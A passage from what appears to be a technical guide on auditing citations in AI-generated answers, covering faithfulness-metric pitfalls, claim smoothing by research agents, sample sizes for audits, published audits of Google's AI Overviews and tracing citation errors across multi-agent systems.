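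The sample has to resemble the claims that the checker will judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for harmful posts, the correction gives misleading results if the items that most people see are harder to judge than those in the sample. In a help centre, the most popular articles might produce unusually complicated answers, so the sample should include those articles in proportion to their use.

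A checker that finds no errors gives little reassurance unless its catch rate is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught about a fifth of the defect types in an automated transaction system. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, but because it missed most defect types, that result gives almost no information about how many there were.

These distortions affect how to interpret published results. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) used an entailment model to check citations in medical answers from four language models, and found support for only 27% to 41% of them. Giving the language models the right documents improved the answers but hardly changed this share. If the entailment model caught 90% of unsupported citations but also rejected 30% of supported ones (both figures are invented), the true share of supported citations would be between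 28% and 52%. The upper figure would be 11 points higher than reported, though most citations would probably still be unsupported.

### A high score with nothing behind it

Some faithfulness scores do not measure whether a source supports an answer. Bal and Puhan also had their model answer the 250 biomedical questions without any retrieved text. Those answers scored 0.978 on faithfulness, while the answers produced with the five search methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902.

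The software Bal and Puhan used counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the context, so answers written without any context scored high on faithfulness. The same answers scored only 0.287 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers written with retrieval. They call the high faithfulness score an artefact and conclude that nobody should report faithfulness alone. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, which could also have raised the scores for all the methods.

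Counting only contradictions as failures would also change the result for E2. E2 describes only part of one coast, so it does not contradict the claim that every Gulf port has one tide a day. All three claims in the example would pass, for a score of 3/3 instead of 1/3 or 2/3. Before comparing two faithfulness scores, a reader should find out whether claims that the source does not mention pass or fail.

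An answer can score well by saying little, even when the score requires support. An answer that copies one sentence from E2 scores 1, and so does an answer that leaves out the cause. When a system declines to answer, it makes no claims, so the score is 0/0, and the software has to exclude it or assign it an arbitrary value. An operator should report the faithfulness score together with the share of questions answered, the number of claims per answer and a measure of relevance.

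### Claim smoothing

A conclusion can pass a check against each source it cites and still misrepresent the sources as a group. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines such a "smoothed" claim as a conclusion that is drawn from several pieces of evidence and at least partly supported by them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

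Suppose an answer concludes that Gulf ports have one high tide a day and cites E2 along with a tide record from Pensacola and a manual that classifies the tides at several ports. E2 and the record partly support the conclusion, and the manual lists Pensacola as diurnal. A checker that looks for supporting text would find some in all three. But the manual also lists Key West as having two high tides a day and Galveston as having a mixed tide.

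Singha Roy and colleagues' method, SmoothScore, looks for both sides.

1. A language model extracts a report's main conclusions and keeps their stated strength and scope.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent searches the full text of every cited document for evidence in its favour.
3. A skeptic agent searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts, limits or qualifies it.
4. Software groups the evidence from both agents by the aspect of the conclusion it concerns, such as cost or accuracy, so that like can be compared with like.
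5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the smoothing is material, and 4 or more that it is severe.

For the tide conclusion, the support agent would return E2 and the Pensacola record, and the skeptic agent would return Key West and Galveston. A judge would probably find the conclusion too broad.

They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The results below are for the largest set, which had 63 to 65 reports and more than 400 conclusions per system.

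| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
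| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Results on the other three sets were similar, with Gemini Deep Research worst and the two GPT models best on each. Gemini also wrote the longest reports. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within a single system the number of documents made almost no difference.

Three patterns recurred. Some conclusions combined findings that no source had tested together, such as three ways of speeding up a model that might interfere with one another. Others left out the conditions under which a result held. The rest were worded too conclusively, such as a claim that one technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the cited papers found only that it reduced the problem. Questions about which of two approaches was better often produced smoothed answers, perhaps because they encourage the system to choose one.

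These scores depend on judgement. Two people scored the same 73 conclusions and agreed exactly on 58% and within one point on 96%. The judge matched one of these people about as often. However, that person gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more, so the shares in the table are approximate. A skeptic agent told to find qualifications may also find some for almost any conclusion, but the judge still found no smoothing in more than a third of the GPT models' conclusions. The gap between Gemini and the rest is much too large for these disagreements to explain.

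One cause may be that agents rarely read the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models rewrite their reports, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of the evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
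|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions help most when the model also has the text that contains the qualifications. A store of explanations makes this easy because its texts are short enough to insert whole. A chunk or summary of E2 that drops the qualification "much of its northern coast" makes a smoothed answer more likely.

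### Checking the explanation against its own evidence

An explanation is a secondary source, so somebody also has to check it against the sources in its evidence field. The same procedure works, with the explanation as the answer and those sources as the cited text.

Suppose E2's only evidence is the Army Corps of Engineers' manual.

| Claim in E2 | What the manual supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
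| The shape of the Gulf weakens the twice-daily tide | The geometry of the Gulf modifies the pull of the Moon and Sun | Partly supported, since the manual's statement is more general |
| This happens along much of the northern coast | One northern port is diurnal and another is mixed | Not established by two ports |
| What remains there is a diurnal tide | Pensacola's tide is diurnal | Supported for Pensacola |

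E2 may well be true, but this evidence is not enough to show it. An editor would have to add classifications for more ports and a source on the cause, or narrow the wording.

Errors at the two stages add up. If E2-like texts support 89% of the claims in a system's answers, and evidence supports 95% of the claims in those texts, then only about 85% of the answers' claims have both kinds of support, assuming the errors are independent.

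The second check matters more when a model wrote the explanation. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which found that about 4,900 model-written summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared ordinary retrieval from research papers with answers from a wiki that a model had compiled from the same papers. Two annotators found that the cited text supported 78% of the sampled claims from ordinary retrieval. For the wiki, one annotator found 78% and the other 86%. But the wiki's answers cite text that a model wrote about the papers, so its scores don't count any mistakes the model made in compiling it.

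Every answer a model writes needs checking, but an explanation needs checking only when someone adds it to the store or edits it, or when its evidence changes. A help centre with 10,000 articles could therefore have a person check the evidence for every article, even if software checks the answers. If the Army Corps later reclassified the tide at Pensacola, an editor could use the evidence field to find which explanations to check again.

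## Auditing a system in use

A system can give wrong answers even when every explanation in its store has been carefully checked, because the retriever may miss the right text or the model may misread it. Complaints aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, since few readers open the citations, so somebody has to examine a sample of the running system's answers. An outside auditor can do this using only the answers and the pages they cite, without access to the store or the model.

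### The procedure

1. Draw questions at random from those that users have asked, with personal details removed. Keep the ones that the system declines to answer.
2. Put each question to the system in a fresh session. On the same day, save the answer, the place of each citation in it, and the full text of every cited page.
3. Check that each link opens.
4. Check that each page is on the subject of the claim that cites it.
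5. Split the answer into claims and judge whether the cited pages support each one.
6. Have people judge a random subset again without seeing the first verdicts.
7. Report every rate with an interval and with the number of answers and claims behind it.

Cited pages need to be saved as soon as the system answers, because they can change. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the summaries that Google places above its search results. In their climate category, which consisted mostly of weather questions, the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. Forecast pages change constantly, and the researchers' software often saved them hours or days after Google had written its answer, so a correct temperature could look invented.

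A link that fails an automated check may still work for a reader, because many publishers refuse requests from software and return the error code 403. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) loaded such pages in a full browser and found that 99.7% were live. For links that really fail, they look for a saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If there is one, the page existed and has since gone. If not, they count the address as invented, although the archive misses some real pages.

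Between 5% and 18% of the links from ten older models and agents failed, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The two faults need different repairs, because a dead page suggests an outdated search index, while an invented address suggests that the model writes addresses itself. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of failing links in the models' final answers fell below 1%.

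In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) at first made a similar mistake. The software counted temporary refusals from a busy database as missing papers, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

Judging whether a source supports a claim takes more than two verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its model judge to distinguish claims that are supported, partly supported, contradicted, or impossible to judge for lack of material. Claims whose cited page failed to load belong in the last group. The judge needs the whole page, or claims whose evidence comes late in a long article will look unsupported. Checking claims one at a time can still miss claim smoothing, so the main conclusions of long answers need a separate check.

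### How many claims to check

Suppose an audit finds that 11% of claims lack support. The operator changes the prompt and wants to know whether the rate has dropped to 8%. Each of the two audits then needs this many claims:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing one that did. With 0.11 and 0.08,

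n = 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,500

An audit needs about 2,000 claims to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. Comparing a single audit with a fixed target of 8% takes only about 750. A spot check of 200 claims is too small, because a result of 11% would have a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%, which includes the target.

The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims in one answer rely on the same pages and tend to fail together. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how similar their verdicts are. If, for illustration, ρ is 0.1 and each answer has 13 claims, the factor is 2.2, so each audit needs about 3,300 claims from 250 answers. An auditor who takes one random claim from each answer needs no correction but has to collect 1,500 answers. Asking the same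 questions in both audits reduces the number of claims needed, because differences between questions then largely cancel out.

An imperfect checker raises the number of claims an audit needs. The example checker in the previous section would report rates of 17.7% and 15.6% instead of 11% and 8%, and telling those two reported rates apart requires about 4,900 independent claims per audit.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

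Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using terms trending in the United States. Google answered 7,583 of them with an overview. Overviews appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, split each overview into claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited. The table covers 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

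| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0%, the figure the researchers report as unsupported. Omission was 2.6 times as common as contradiction. An omitted claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the links.

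The true share of unsupported claims could be lower, because the software did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. About 60% of the claims marked incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, which is unlikely, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

It could also be higher. Two people re-judged 100 verdicts, 20 of each kind, and after settling their differences they agreed with the model on 98. The other two verdicts, one "clear" and one "vague", were too generous. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, and the 20 "clear" verdicts in the sample represent 82,933 claims. An auditor should therefore have people re-judge far more of the most common verdict, where even a small error rate changes the total. The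 model also skipped about one fact in six when it listed the claims, and nobody knows how many of those had support.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied medical questions. On 16 to 18 September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. They obtained 3,474 usable overviews containing 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. Only about half of these could go to the checker:

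| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and checkable | 12,175 | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| Undecided because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

The checker was HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that the company Oumi trained to compare text with sources. It classified 5,735 of the checkable statements, or 47.1%, as supported.

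People also judged 100 of the statements. They found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. The checker recognised 76.1% of the statements that people accepted and 90.9% of those that they rejected. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied here to the supported share, gives

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected figure is 56.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The uncorrected 47.1% had an interval only two points wide, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. Collecting four times as many human verdicts would roughly halve the interval, whereas checking ten times as many overviews would hardly change it. Each of the 100 statements had only one human judge, so the study doesn't measure how often people would disagree.

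### Why the two results differ

One audit found support for 89% of claims and the other for 47% of statements, but their designs differed in almost every respect.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sports | Health questions, typically about 30 words long |
| Unit | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that count | All pages the overview cites | Only those cited for that statement |
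| Checker | A general language model | A small classifier |
| Pages without text | Claim counts as unsupported if no other page supports it | Statement left out if no readable page supports it |

Differences in the questions probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two audits. Support was 49.9% among the 1,714 shortest and simplest health questions, barely above the overall figure, and 52.2% among the questions with the shortest grading lists, which the researchers used as a sign of low complexity. In the other audit, health had the highest support of the 19 categories, at 94.8% of claims, but it contained only 74 overviews and the trending health searches were probably easier.

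The unit that each audit checks matters more. HallOumi accepts a sentence only if a single stretch of a cited page, up to 1,600 tokens long, supports it, and a paragraph passes if at least half of its factual sentences do. If a sentence combines three facts, each with an independent 89% chance of support, it would pass only about 70% of the time (0.89³). Real errors cluster, so the effect is smaller. But a sentence that takes one fact from the top of a page and another from the bottom can fail even though the page supports both. The other audit would accept the two facts separately.

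The rule about which pages count shifts results in the same direction. Suppose an overview states that Pensacola has one high tide a day, citing E1 beside that sentence and E2 two lines later, and only E2 supports the claim. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Both rules are valid, but the first tests whether the evidence is anywhere among the links, while the second tests whether it is at the link a reader would click.

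Correcting for HallOumi's strictness narrows the 42-point gap by about 10 points. Correcting how the two audits treat missing pages would widen it. The first audit counts uncollected pages against Google, which makes its support rate too low. The second leaves out undecided statements, which probably makes its rate too high, because each of them had already failed on every page the checker could read.

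Google may also have changed its system between April and September. An audit by Oumi used about 4,000 short factual questions, a newer version of HallOumi, and the exact passages that the overviews linked to. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages failed to support 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% with Gemini 3. An answer fails if any part of it lacks support. By the same standard, 58% of the overviews in the first audit failed. The similarity between 56% and 58% could be a coincidence, since the questions and checkers differ, but it shows how an 11% error rate and one above 50% can both describe similar answers.

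So neither 11% nor 53% is the error rate of AI Overviews. For the trending searches, most claims had support somewhere in the linked pages. For the health questions, the pages linked beside a statement often did not support it, and even at the favourable end of the interval nearly a third of the cited statements lacked support. Running both checkers and both sets of rules on the same saved answers, changing one thing at a time, would show how much each difference contributes. Both groups have published their data and code.

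A support rate is also a poor guide to whether the answers are right. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the grades for accuracy and completeness had no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on these criteria, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Google's model may be answering mainly from its weights and finding sources afterwards, but the researchers point out that they can't establish this from their data.

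### Research agents that cite the web

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports, so they have more chances to make citation errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked each citation in three ways. Software tested whether the link opened, one model judge assessed whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and another assessed whether it supported the claim's facts. A claim failed the last test if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge's result was uncertain.

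| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

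More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 closed models, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. An audit that checked only whether links worked and sources were on topic would have rated GPT-5.4 among the best, although fewer than half of its citations supported their claims.

The researchers then varied how many times two of the agents could use their tools, mostly to search and open pages. The table gives the share of citations that supported the claims they were cited for.

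| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, in which the models mix up facts as the number of sources grows. Claude's steady decline fits that explanation. GPT-5.4 lost most of its score in two drops, between 2 and 10 tool calls and between 100 and 150, and changed little in between. An agent with two tool calls can cite only a few pages, so the first row is probably based on few citations.

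The judging method may also have lowered these scores. The topic judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words, and the researchers don't say whether the support judge saw whole pages. If it had the same limit, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came later in the page. The limit could also have exaggerated the decline if agents that searched more cited longer documents.

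The judge also checked each claim against one citation at a time, so a sentence with two sources, each supporting half of it, would fail twice. Agents that search more may well attach more sources to each sentence, and separate checking alone would then produce some decline in measured support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. Leung and colleagues found that model judges also reject many good citations. The ranking of the models and the gap between topic and support are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

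Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, and their scores on this test may be quite different. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests some of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on the narrower task of saying whether a research question had already been studied and naming the papers that answered it. In a part of that test with live web search, models that separately checked claims that a paper had answered the question rejected 25 of 28 wrong ones, excluding Astra's answers. Some of these errors therefore seem to occur during answering even though the models can judge the paper correctly, so a separate check after writing could remove many of them.

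### Citations that exist and citations that support

Jeong checked whether citations pointed to real records and, separately, whether those records supported the claims. Three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions using ten research databases and produced 4,863 citations. About 35 of these, or 0.7%, pointed to no real record. A model judge then compared the real records with the claims they were cited for and rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim at all. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for how well an mRNA vaccine works but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

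The 15.9% depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 put the share at 10.6% for the same citations. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but reading the full text of 149 papers gave almost the same rate, 16.1%. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did and agreed with them only weakly. The result depends even more on whether partial support counts as a pass, because the first judge found full support for only 37.4% of citations and partial support for 46.7%.

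Older systems often failed at a more basic task, identifying the source of an excerpt. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took 200 excerpts from news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool to name the article, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

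Grok 3 cited a link that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The test measured whether a tool could find the source of a quotation, not whether a source supported a claim, and the researchers ran each query only once. Its figures can't be compared directly with those of later audits, but broken links, common in this test, are now a much smaller problem than real pages that don't support the claim.

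### Finding the step that failed

An outside audit can show that a claim lacks support but usually can't show why. The operator can find out why from the system's records if they include the chunks the retriever returned, the chunks that went into the model's input, and the version of each chunk.

Suppose an audit finds that the system said Pensacola gets two high tides a day and cited E1. The operator first checks whether the store contains E2, then whether the retriever listed it, and then whether it reached the model. The operator also puts E2 into the input by hand and asks again. If the answer is now right, the fault lies in the store or the search, and if it is still wrong, the model misreads or ignores the text.

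| Symptom | Likely cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No stored text answers the question | The store | Add an explanation, or have the system decline |
| The right text is missing from the first search list | Chunking, embedding or search terms | The chunk's wording and its rank in an exact search |
| The right text is on the list but not in the model's input | Ranking, or too small a k | The reranker's score for that text |
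| The right text is in the input, but the answer conflicts with it | Writing | The other inserted texts, and the model's answer without any |
| Another inserted text supports the claim, but not the cited one | Citing | The rule or prompt that attaches citations |
| The cited text supports the claim, but the claim is false | The stored explanation | The evidence behind that explanation |
| The page supported the claim on the day of the answer but no longer does | A changed source | The saved copy and its date |

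Auditors of AI Overviews can't work through this table, because Google's search results and model inputs are not public. Even the operator of a system with several agents may find this hard, since each agent rewrites what the last one passed on. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* They studied three open-source research systems in which searcher agents extract or summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from that material, and an orchestrator produces the report.

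Their method judges each agent only against its own input. For one sentence that an agent has written, a language model works through these tests:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't support all of it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
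3. It looks for citations in the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these are not enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

If the sentence passes every test, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the tests there. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

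In the tide example, a researcher's note might read "much of the northern Gulf coast has one high tide a day" and cite E2. If the orchestrator wrote "the whole Gulf coast" instead, that would be a hallucination. If it copied the note but left out the citation, the output would be uncited. An explanation of the flooded road that drew on both E1 and E4 but cited only E4 would have insufficient citations.

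Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to reports on 20 questions.

| System | Report sentences that their citations support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in the final reports of AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation errors. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. The researchers suspect that the type of error depends more on the strength of the model than on how the agents are arranged, but they did not test the same system with different models.

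The orchestrator's large share of the errors may partly reflect how the method traces them. In AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 31%, but much of what the researcher wrote never reached the report. The method also starts from the final report and stops at the first error it meets, so it misses any earlier error behind one that the orchestrator made. An operator who repaired only the orchestrator might then find faults in earlier steps.

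The results suggested two changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts copied from single web pages, since only 4% of those extracts had lost necessary context. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change alone raised the share of sentences with supporting citations from 64.5% to about 70%. The share of citations that were relevant rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction, while report quality stayed the same.

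The five-point gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of three to four points, although using the same questions throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The tracing method also makes errors. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 76% of 50 sentences, so an operator should read a few dozen of the traced errors before rebuilding an agent based on them.
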